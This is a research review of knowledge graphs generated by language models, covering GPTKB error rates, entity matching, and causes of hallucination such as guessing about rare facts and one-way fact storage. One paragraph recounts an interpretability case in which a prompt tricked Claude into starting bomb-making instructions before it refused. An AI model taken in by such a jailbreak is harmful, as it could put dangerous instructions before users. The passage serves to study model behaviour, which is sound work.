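In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The automatic check rated 75.5% of the triples true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. It confirmed 85.3% of the entities and found no support for 11.3%. A manual check of 100 triples rated a similar share true (75%) but only 14% false.

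The true and false rates are both more than double those of the first version. They could both rise because the "plausible" group shrank from 61% to 5%. The judge was again Llama 3.1 70B reading five search snippets, but it now had three labels for triples instead of four, which may have pushed doubtful cases into "true" or "false".

The model probably accounts for a good part of the gain in true triples. The original GPTKB paper compared three models on graphs of about 20,000 entities each. Web evidence supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% of those from GPT-4o, a much larger model than GPT-4o-mini. The shares of confirmed entities were 80%, 95% and 98%, in the same order. Because the graphs were about the same size, this is the cleanest evidence that stronger models invent less.

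Version 1.5 has a lower rate of invented entities but more of them in total. About 690,000 of its 6.1 million entities (11.3%) have no web support, some 200,000 more than in its predecessor.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not verify as correct. In 32, the object was wrong, usually a real entity closely related to the right one. For example, the graph lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but McKinley was a nineteenth-century politician who had represented the 17th. Nine triples had non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure subjects. The other nine had meaningless relations, probably because the program had merged relations that differ. Invented subjects therefore account for at most 18% of this small sample, and a check for non-existent entities alone would miss most of the errors.

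Ghosh and colleagues also provoked errors by asking about marriages that the graph records in only one direction. The graph often states that A is married to B but not that B is married to A. For 100 such cases, they asked GPT-4.1 to name B's spouse. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases and no name in 13%. They class the remaining 78% as hallucinations. A few of those might be real spouses from other marriages, but the result is still poor, because the same model had supplied these marriages when asked about A.

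### GPT-5.1: is the graph really 94.5% true?

GPTKB 2.0 appeared in August 2026. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write the triples and the smaller GPT-5-mini to sort and match entities. The run took 70 days and cost $6,992. The table shows its results alongside those of the earlier versions.

| | GPTKB | Version 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the triples | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
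| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.45 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Entities absent from Wikidata | 63% | 57% | 36.8% |
| Entities confirmed / unconfirmed | 74% / 17% | 85.3% / 11.3% | 96% / 2% |
| Triples true / plausible / false | 31% / 61% / 7% | 75.5% / 5.0% / 19.5% | 94.5% / 2.5% / 2.0% |
| Checker | Model | Model | Human |

False triples fell by nine tenths in a year, according to the last three rows, but almost everything else changed along with the model. The new prompt asks for 25 to 50 facts about popular subjects instead of 50 to 100. The graph is smaller because the program stopped after asking about roughly a million entities. The program starts with the entities nearest the seed, so a shorter run stays with better-known subjects, which is consistent with the lower share of entities absent from Wikidata. People found no support for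 4.6% of the absent entities.

The change that matters most is that the checkers had a description of each subject. The model itself had written these descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they may bias the judge. The rates without descriptions, 80.0% true and 7.7% false, are averages over three model judges, and the second average conceals an enormous disagreement:

| Judge, without descriptions | True | Plausible | False |
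|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed search queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own search queries | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own search queries | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The Llama row is the closest match for version 1.5, since both used a Llama judge, fixed queries and no descriptions. Between the two, the true rate rose from 75.5% to 79.9%, barely more than chance would explain with samples of 1,000, and the false rate went from 19.5% to 19.9%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore disappears when the check stays roughly the same.

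This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPTKB 2.0, which is designed to let several entities share a name. Some of the 19.9% must therefore be true triples that the judge checked against a different entity with the same name. The other two judges, which could rephrase a failed search, also rated very few triples false. But they rated the doubtful triples "plausible" rather than true, and all three judges put the true rate between 76% and 84%.

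In *Beyond Questions*, a separate check, Giordano and Razniewski gave 20 models the older GPTKB prompt, which has bare names and no descriptions. A single judge then compared the triples with a fixed set of evidence from Wikipedia and other web pages. The pages supported 84.4% of the triples from GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5.1. The judge accepted only 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia itself, so the practical ceiling for this score is nearer 91.5% than 100%. From these results together, I would guess that between 80% and 95% of the triples in GPTKB 2.0 are true.

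Any such rate also depends on how much a model writes. In tests before the main run, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano, the smallest of three models, had the highest share of true triples, 86.5% against 83.5% for GPT-5.1. But it wrote a median of 8 triples per entity, while GPT-5.1 wrote 47. GPT-5-nano was also the most accurate of the 20 models Giordano and Razniewski tested, at 92.8%, but its triples covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference pages.

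### What 2% means for 38 million triples

The human checker judged 4 of 200 sampled triples false, or 2%. At that rate, about 770,000 of the 38.45 million triples would be false. This estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 5.0%, or roughly 210,000 to 1.9 million false triples.

That range accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the checker, one of the paper's authors, labelled every triple correctly. A second author relabelled 100 of them and agreed on 90. The choice of judge matters even more, since Gemini's 1.4% would mean about 540,000 false triples and Llama's 19.9% would mean about 7.7 million.

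The word "false" also covers errors milder than inventing an entity. One published example is a triple that wrongly gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a real book by the economist John Hicks. *GPTKB Studio*, the tool paper from November 2026, measures speed and the merging of entities, so it has no newer accuracy figure. It does mention an error by the newer model GPT-6-Luna, which put the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the base of the building instead of the top. The building and its wings are real, and only the link between them is wrong.

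### Two Munichs and 365 members of the Eurozone

The actor Mathieu Amalric appeared in the 2005 film *Munich*. If a model records this as (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich) in a graph that identifies entities by name, the triple links him to the German city. When a later prompt asks for facts about "Munich", the model describes the city, and the film never gets an entry.

Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family relations in version 1.5 that link fictional characters to real people. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has a wife, Eliza, but when the model reached her in the queue, it described the historical woman. Each answer may be accurate on its own, but the graph has drifted from the fictional Eliza to the real one.

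To prevent this, GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity an identifier and a one-sentence description. Suppose the graph already contains Munich the city when the triple about Amalric arrives. The program retrieves the five entities with the most similar names and gives GPT-5-mini their descriptions along with the triple. The model can choose one, answer that none matches, or answer that it is unsure. Here none should match, since a city is not an actor's notable work. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the new entity from the triple, and a second check compares it with the descriptions of entities that have exactly the same name. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the prompt includes its description to specify which Munich the model should write about.

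The method reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. It also kept apart about 132,000 entities that share a name with at least one other, including 309 called "Faculty of Law". For example, the Eurozone has 365 members in the name-based version of the graph and 30 in GPTKB 2.0. The real number is 21, and Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to confusion between countries and their governments.

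Most of the 365 are presumably alternative names for real members, so the fall to 30 probably does not represent the removal of 335 false facts. The name-based version has exactly as many entities as GPTKB 2.0 has names, so the two appear to contain the same model output, grouped differently. Merging the names makes the graph far more usable, but it does not make any individual statement more accurate.

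Manual checks found that the matching usually works. When the program merged two mentions with the same name, it was right in 98 of 100 cases, and when it merged different names, it was right in 91. All 100 pairs of namesakes that it had kept apart were distinct. In one failure, Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a sixteenth-century duke, was the son of Eleonora Gonzaga, but the program linked him to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name as his mother who lived a century later.

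Hu and colleagues also built a smaller graph without the second check. In 22 of 100 merges, the graph contained further duplicates of the same entity, which shows that comparing descriptions helps with matching. The prompts used to generate triples still included descriptions, though, so the experiment does not show how many false triples those descriptions prevent.

The matching also seems to depend on which models do it. *GPTKB Studio* used smaller open models to build graphs on narrow topics such as ancient Babylon, and found that 78% of merges were correct (95% interval: 66% to 89%). Most errors joined related things, as when the program merged the German word for "sun god" into the god Shamash. A more cautious setting improved the merges but left more duplicates, with 1,104 entities for Babylon instead of 662.

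### The same question, asked again

Repeated runs might expose a model's inventions, since a guess should vary more than a memory. The original GPTKB paper asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The model gave about 21 triples in each of 52 runs and about 38 in each of 32 runs. Ten runs produced output that the program could not read, and the paper does not account for the other six. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 distinct triples, each of which appeared in 14 runs on average. So the model has a stable core of facts about Bush, along with others that appear only in some runs.

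Whole graphs vary more. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* reports ten runs on ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same seed and prompt and the setting that minimises randomness. Each graph had around 1,670 entities. To compare two runs, the researchers divided the number of names in both graphs by the number in at least one, and the average was 0.33. For two graphs of equal size, this means about half the names in one also appear in the other. Some of the remaining names differ only in spelling. The score was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata, so the entities that are hardest to verify are also the least likely to appear again in another run.

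Some models never finish writing the graph. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities about Babylon when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours, and DeepSeek-R1 had produced 190,000. Much of this output was invented, such as made-up Wikidata identifiers, or irrelevant, such as Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. A third model, Teuken 7B, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and each longer version counted as a new entity. Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish in Italian, German and French, where it kept producing longer variants of names it had already used. Continued growth on a narrow topic is a useful warning sign of invented or irrelevant entities, and it can be spotted without fact-checking.

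The evidence is mixed on whether separating duplicates during construction makes runs more alike. In *GPTKB Studio*, it reduced the variation between runs in the number of entities from 14% of the average to 3% for Babylon, but increased it from 11% to 20% for the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. There were only three runs of each kind, so neither change is strong evidence.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* recommends keeping only triples that appear in at least three of ten runs. In its tests, 75% of the names in one set of entities shared by three runs had a close match in another such set, compared with 58% for single runs. The paper did not test whether the remaining triples were more accurate. The filter should remove one-off inventions, but it will keep false triples that the model produces consistently.

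Comparing different models is a stricter test, since they are less likely to share the same mistakes. Saeed and Razniewski started GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 from the same seed and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three sets. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims about these shared subjects, against 78.6% in a separate sample of GPT-5-mini's articles. But Wikipedia covers 94% of the shared subjects and only 72% of the others, so the models may mostly agree on subjects that are already famous.

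## Why do models invent entities and drift from the facts?

Training leads language models to guess because it teaches them to produce text that resembles their training data. When those data barely mention an entity, a plausible falsehood resembles them about as closely as the truth does. Models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but these signals seem to control the answer less than researchers thought in 2024. Other errors occur because models learn names without identifiers and often learn a relation in only one direction. The cause of drift over a long text is the least settled, because most of the evidence comes from reading outputs.

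### Rare facts and the incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They compare writing statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to sort come from the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must be giving some falsehoods too much probability, so it will also write some of them. For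 any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

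Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, no method can sort the correct date from the wrong ones better than chance. The sorting error is then about one half, and the bound implies that almost every date the model gives will be wrong.

To estimate how often a model faces such people, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training data contain ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, four give Marie Curie's, and two obscure engineers get one each. The *singleton rate* is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, so about a fifth of future birthday questions should concern people whom the data never covered. With N training statements, the bound becomes:

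error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This bound holds with at least 99% probability. With ten statements, the third term is about 15 and the bound is useless. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.18 − δ. So a well-calibrated model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time, even if every statement in its training data were correct. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, earlier proved a simpler version without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

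The singletons indicate how much the data leave out. Even a model that remembered every mention, including those of facts it saw only once, would err at about this rate, because it would be guessing about everyone the data omit.

Applied to knowledge graphs, the argument implies that models will write false triples about obscure subjects. It could also explain invented entities, although Kalai and colleagues do not discuss graphs. A model that guesses the name of an engineer's spouse may produce a name that belongs to nobody, whereas a wrong birthday is still a real date. The proof assumes that answers are random and unrelated to each other, which fits birthdays and most marriages but fits nationality less well, because a model can often guess nationality correctly from a surname and a birthplace. In extraction, such a guess would produce a triple that is true but unsupported by the source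 text.

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Later training could teach them to decline, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right spouse. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, naming someone averages 0.3 points and declining scores zero. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, naming someone averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining is better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for declining. Hits@1, the usual score for knowledge graph completion, has the same flaw because a blank and an invented name both score zero.

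This shows that guessing raises test scores, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scores. The study did not compare two models trained under different scoring rules. Training can evidently also push models away from guessing, since GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people in Giordano and Razniewski's experiment.

### Signals for known and unknown names

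A model that could detect which names it has no facts about could leave their entries blank. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for an internal signal of this kind in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models from Google and Meta. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

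They also *steered* the model by adding a feature to its internal state while it processed a question. With the unknown-name feature added, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. With the known-name feature added, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player whom it had declined to discuss without steering. The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the model draw less on the name when retrieving facts, while the known-name feature made them draw on it more.

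Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. When researchers asked about an unknown person called Michael Batkin, Claude declined to answer. When they activated the "known answer" features, it replied that Batkin plays chess. The same suppression can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. For example, Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote.

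In a graph, this would produce false triples about half-familiar subjects, such as a scientist whose name appears in many reference lists but whose career the training data never describe. It may also help invented series grow. One of the invented entities in the first GPTKB is Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, and K.I.T.T. is the name of a well-known television car.

Later work has weakened the idea of a simple switch. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering in Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown entities, and the model declined 79% of them, up from 33%. But steering had pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. At a high but natural value, the share declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones reproduced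 just 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, again within the range of chance. The interventions on Claude had also needed unusually high strengths.

Che and Li then tried a broader signal, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying this signal reproduced 89% of the normal difference in Llama 3.1 8B but only 27% in Gemma. Removing it eliminated only 7% of the difference in Llama but 61% in Gemma. So familiarity can affect whether a model answers, but nobody has isolated the mechanism that normally determines this. Che and Li also cite a replication in Qwen models, in which steering one feature did not improve calibration and removing several increased hallucination.

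A model's internal activity can also distinguish fabricated names from real ones while the model still hardly ever declines to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish models. Even in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, internal activity separated famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet models of every size almost never declined. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 fabricated athletes and 7 of 42 well-known ones, so the difference comes from the models rather than the prompts.

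Gemma-4-12B also declined for 28 of 42 athletes who were real but obscure, slightly more than for the fabricated ones. The internal signals in the Bielik study were too weak to distinguish an obscure person from a non-existent one. A program that used familiarity to filter a graph would therefore remove many rare but real entities along with the invented ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem.

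Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* why models so often answer despite such signals. They gave ten models questions with and without valid answers. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest candidate for starting an answer with its strongest candidate for declining. On average, the answering candidate was stronger for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

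A model processes its input through a stack of layers. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining mostly acted in the last fifth of the layers, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the parts that favoured declining reduced wrong decisions to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrong decisions to decline from 32.0% to 41.5%. Two of the three question sets used passages that lacked the answer. This is close to extraction from a document that does not state a fact, so the same imbalance could produce unsupported triples.

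Asking a model about its own knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### Names without identifiers

A language model works with strings of text, and in its training data a string such as "Munich" mostly refers to the city. Without other clues, the model therefore tends to describe the city even when "Munich" in the graph refers to the film.

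Most evidence for this explanation comes from models' outputs, such as the errors in GPTKB and the preference for popular candidates when models match names in historical texts. Che and Li provide some evidence from inside a model. They asked Gemma 2 2B the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. They then copied the model's whole internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the alias. This recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the model had the facts but retrieved them less reliably from the less familiar name. The experiment did not test entities that share a name.

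Fame alone doesn't explain which entity a model picks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidates. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the better known, whereas simply favouring famous people would have led to more. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% for one GPT model and from 34.2% to 17.4% for one Claude model.

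This may be compatible with the earlier finding that models choose the most popular name too often when "none of the above" is correct, although the two results seem to conflict. A model has more facts about a famous scientist, including facts that rule the scientist out. Those facts help when the model compares two clearly different people, but they cause errors when one name could refer to both a celebrity and somebody obscure.

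### Facts stored in one direction

Berglund and colleagues found a failure they called the *reversal curse* when they trained models on invented facts worded in only one order. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", the models could complete a sentence that began with A, but when the question started from B, they did no better than chance at supplying A. Kalai and colleagues include the reversal curse among the known causes of hallucination.

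A model can recall (actor, mother, M) and still fail to name M's child because of how it learns. When a text names one person before another, training teaches the model to predict the second name from the first, but not the first from the second. Many texts about a famous actor mention the actor's mother, but few begin with the mother.

In a graph, this can leave a relation recorded in only one direction, or with a false triple in the other, as with the one-sided marriages that GPT-4.1 wrote. Its 9% success rate on those marriages probably overstates the problem, because Ghosh and colleagues chose cases in which the graph already lacked the reverse triple. The less famous spouse may also be a rare entity about whom the model has few facts, in which case ordinary guessing would produce the same errors. The training experiments with invented facts are stronger evidence, because the researchers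 controlled what the models had seen.

Marriage is symmetric, so a program can add the reverse of every spouse triple without querying a model. This fills in missing reverse triples, but it also adds a second false triple for every false marriage.

### Errors that build on earlier ones

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a model wrongly writes that an engineer studied in Vienna, it may then name an Austrian professor as the engineer's supervisor, because that fits the text so far. This is one possible reason why LLaMA 2 models from 2023 tended to get facts right early in a passage and wrong later in *Know When To Stop*.

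Another explanation for why accuracy falls over the course of a text is that models write the facts they recall best first and then run out of them. Chance alone would not cause this decline. If every fact has an independent 95% chance of being right, a list of ten is entirely correct only about 60% of the time, but the tenth fact is as reliable as the first. Accuracy falls only if the later facts are less reliable, either because earlier mistakes misled the model or because the later facts are more obscure.

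Some evidence from inside a model suggests that models don't easily change course once they start answering. Anthropic studied a prompt that tricked Claude into spelling out "BOMB" and starting to give instructions for making one. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and Claude refused only after completing it. This was a safety test with one model, and factual mistakes may behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision to answer, which is made before the first word, so their result doesn't show how one false sentence affects the next.

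The closest evidence for newer models comes from Giordano and Razniewski, who found that web pages supported a smaller share of triples when prompts suggested longer lists. Suppose a longer list adds ten triples to the original ten, and support falls from GPT-5.4's 77.7% to 72%. Web pages would then support only about 66% of the added triples. Longer answers therefore still seem to be less accurate in 2026, but these figures can't establish whether early mistakes mislead the model or it runs out of facts. A direct test would plant a false statement early in an answer and measure whether later statements became less accurate.

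Errors can also build up across prompts, as with the invented series in GPTKB. Invented names multiply if each one leads, on average, to more than one new invented name. The test with 100 made-up names allows a rough calculation of how easily this could happen. The middle column includes names that the model rejected.

| Model | Triples per made-up name | Share of triples that must introduce another invented name for growth |
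|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.13 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.17 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.44 | 5% |

For the number of invented entities to grow, nearly half of GPT-5.4's triples about made-up subjects would have to introduce another invented entity, which seems unlikely. For DeepSeek V3.2, one in twenty would be enough. Growth is easier than the table indicates if models accept their own inventions more readily than names made up by people.

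### What a restriction in the prompt could change

A prompt can supply a missing fact as text or let the model leave a slot blank, but it cannot add the fact to the model's memory. The table matches each mechanism with the restriction most likely to help.

| Mechanism | Evidence from interventions | Restriction that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing about rare facts | None, but a proof for a simplified case | A source text or an escape value |
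| Weak influence of familiarity | Large effects from strong steering, small or inconsistent ones from natural values | An escape value |
| Names without identifiers | Copying the internal state for a common name restores accuracy | A description of the entity |
| One-way storage | Models trained on one word order fail on the other | A source text that states the fact |
| Building on earlier errors | One Claude case on a different kind of task | Short slots in separate prompts |

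The last column doesn't list an ontology because an ontology mainly controls the form of a triple. If the prompt permits the relation "spouse", a model with no information about an engineer's marriage still has to guess or decline. A template that requires a spouse could make guessing more likely.

Stating an entity's type might help with namesakes, though. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tried to change the type that Qwen3 models assign to an entity by copying in part of the internal state for another entity. For example, they tested whether copying from Australia would make a model call Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands. They could often change the type, but they only partly avoided disturbing other facts. This side effect may be useful when "Munich" means the film, because a prompt that specifies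 a film should change the other facts as well. But when the model has the right entity and only its type is wrong, correcting the type could also change facts that should stay the same.

A fixed list of answers directly prevents invented names. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that models fabricate less when they choose from a limited set of options. But the list adds no information about the subject, so a model that guesses may pick the wrong real entity instead of inventing one.

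An escape value, which lets the model leave a field blank, addresses guessing most directly, but its effect depends heavily on how the model was trained. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. Bielik and Gemma-4-12B received identical prompts, but only Gemma regularly declined to answer about unfamiliar athletes. The same escape value could therefore prevent many false triples from one model and almost none from another.

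## Does showing the model an entity's existing description keep a new description accurate?

Showing a model the old description probably helps it describe the right entity. It is much less certain that this reduces factual errors, because no study appears to have compared error counts with and without the old description. CP-KGC, the method built around this idea, was tested by how well another program predicted missing triples after reading the new text. Text with false statements can also improve those predictions. Studies that check facts find modest gains when a model works from triples or notes.

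### Why completion systems want new descriptions

SimKGC and similar completion systems use a text encoder, usually the small language model BERT, to turn an entity's name and description into a list of numbers. They rank candidate answers by comparing these lists. The encoder accepts only a limited amount of text, so the program cuts off the end of a long description, along with any useful facts there. A short description gives the encoder little information about the entity.

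The two standard test sets have opposite problems with description length. FB15k-237 covers people, films and places from Freebase, a former Google knowledge graph, and its descriptions average 139 tokens. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and most of its descriptions are brief definitions.

*Multi-perspective Improvement of Knowledge Graph Completion with Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents MPIKGC, a system that asks a language model for everything it can recall about an entity. Its description prompt begins "Please provide all information about", followed by the entity's name, and asks for a rationale before the answer. The prompt does not include the entity's existing description, so the model can identify the entity only by its name.

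In the paper's example of this prompt, the model gives the film director Michael Bay's birthday as 17 September 1965, but he was born on 17 February. This is the kind of guess that Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts predicts, although Bay is famous. The wrong birthday does no harm to a system that predicts who directed which film, so the error would not show up in the test scores. Xu and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the generated text, but they name hallucination as a possible problem and plan to develop "restricted prompts".

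### How CP-KGC rewrites a description

Yang, Fang and Zhou (2023), in *CP-KGC*, put the old description in the prompt. Their method, which they revised in 2024, has four steps:

1. A length test decides whether a description needs compressing or expanding. In the 2023 version, this choice applies to whole test sets, with compression for FB15k-237 and expansion for WN18RR.
2. The compression prompt contains the old text and asks for a one-sentence summary. The expansion prompt gives the entity's name and old definition and asks for synonyms that fit the definition.
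3. A script cleans the output. For synonyms, the program also keeps only words whose BERT representation is very close to the entity's (a similarity of at least 0.9). Looser thresholds generally made predictions worse than the original descriptions did.
4. The researchers retrain SimKGC on the new text and test it on hidden triples.

The summary prompt restricts the model much more than the synonym prompt does. A summary needs no facts beyond the old description, so anyone can check it against that text. Synonyms have to come from the model's memory, and the definition only indicates which sense of the word to use.

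One example of compression is the entry for the 2007 film *Spider-Man 3*, which shares its name with a video game. The model shortens the old description from 278 tokens to 29, keeping the year, the director, the distributor and four of the actors. The old description identifies the film, which should keep the model from describing the game instead. But the film is presumably better known, so a model given only the name might have described it anyway. The game's entry would be a harder test, because a model given only the name would probably describe the film.

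WordNet has many more shared names. In WN18RR, 4,477 shared words account for 12,873 of the 40,943 entries, or 31%. "Frock", a case in the 2024 revision, usually means a woman's dress, but it can also mean a cleric's habit or, as a verb, to put a frock on someone. A model given only the word tends to drift towards the more common meaning, and a definition in the prompt steers it towards the intended one.

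Examples in the 2023 version, written by GPT-3.5-turbo, show that this steering is imperfect. The definition works well for "restitution", where the model gives "compensation" for the sense of money paid for a loss and "renewal" for the sense of returning something to its original state. Without a definition, it lists words for both senses together.

The definition works less well for "toggle". Without one, the model lists words such as "switch", "button" and "knob". One WordNet sense is the verb meaning to provide something with toggles. Even with this definition in the prompt, the model drifts to the more common sense and answers "switch", "button" and "lever". For the sense of a fastener made of a peg, pin or crosspiece, it mostly repeats words from the definition, such as "peg", which is not a synonym for "toggle".

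### Small gains in prediction

The table compares CP-KGC with MPIKGC's open prompt. Each cell gives SimKGC's mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, before and after the descriptions change. This score measures how highly SimKGC ranks the hidden answer.

| New text | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| MPIKGC, from the name alone | 65.6 → 65.6 | 32.7 → 33.0 |
| CP-KGC, 2023 version | 66.6 → 67.3 | 33.6 → 33.8 |
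| CP-KGC, 2024 revision | 63.8 → 64.8 | 32.5 → 32.9 |

The largest gain is one point. SimKGC's starting score on WN18RR varies by 2.8 points across the three rows, presumably because the researchers trained it differently. A one-point gain within a single study may still be real, but it is small compared with this variation.

The revision is also inconsistent about which model produced its gain on FB15k-237. The main results table lists the score of 32.9 under text from GPT-3.5-turbo, but a later table lists the same numbers under Qwen-turbo, an Alibaba model, and gives GPT-3.5-turbo a score of 32.5, which is no improvement. The later table is probably right, because in the 2023 version GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries slightly lowered the score on this test set, from 33.6 to 33.5.

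On FB15k-237, the open prompt helped about as much as the constrained one. If higher scores meant more accurate descriptions, the two prompts would produce about equally accurate descriptions. On WN18RR, only CP-KGC improved the score, which fits the idea that definitions help with words that have several senses. But the studies used different language models and added different kinds of text, so the prompts may not explain the difference.

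By far the biggest gain came on UMLS, a small medical test set with 135 entities. There, Yang and colleagues retrained KG-BERT, an older completion model, and its score rose from 64.8 with the original long descriptions to 79.8 with short new ones. But KG-BERT scored 85.1 with no descriptions, so the new ones still lowered its score, though by much less than the originals did.

### Did the constrained prompt reduce hallucination?

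The abstract of the 2023 version presents the constrained prompt as a way to reduce hallucination. The experiments measure predictions of missing triples and how often each model returned a usable answer. They do not check whether the new descriptions are true or match the old ones, so they do not test the abstract's claim. The revision includes the cases of "frock" and "Spider-Man" instead of a full comparison with unconstrained prompts.

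Response counts are also a poor measure of quality. On WN18RR, GPT-4 left no entries unanswered, GPT-3.5-turbo left four, Llama 2 7B left 1,601 and Llama 2 13B left 3,289. Yet SimKGC achieved the best mean reciprocal rank on that test set when trained on text from Llama 2 7B, which failed to follow the instructions for 4% of entries. The score was 67.3, against 67.1 with text from GPT-4.

A direct test would ask one model to describe the same entities twice, once from the name alone and once with the existing description. People would then check whether each text is about the right entity and whether each statement is true. They should count errors per statement, because a 29-token summary has less room for error than a full paragraph. The sample should also include many lesser-known namesakes, since the name alone is often enough to identify a famous entity.

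Other work on generated descriptions has the same gap. *Transformer-Based Multimodal Knowledge Graph Completion with Link-Aware Contexts* (2025) uses descriptions that a model writes partly from images, and warns that they can contain hallucinated facts. It assesses them by their similarity to descriptions in a database and by whether they mention the entities. A description with one wrong date would score well on both.

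### One supplied fact and several from memory

A triple in the prompt restricts the model less than a full description does, because it supplies only one fact. In *Contextualization Distillation from Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave triples to Google's PaLM 2 and asked for a paragraph introducing both entities and their relationship. They then used these paragraphs as extra training data for smaller completion models.

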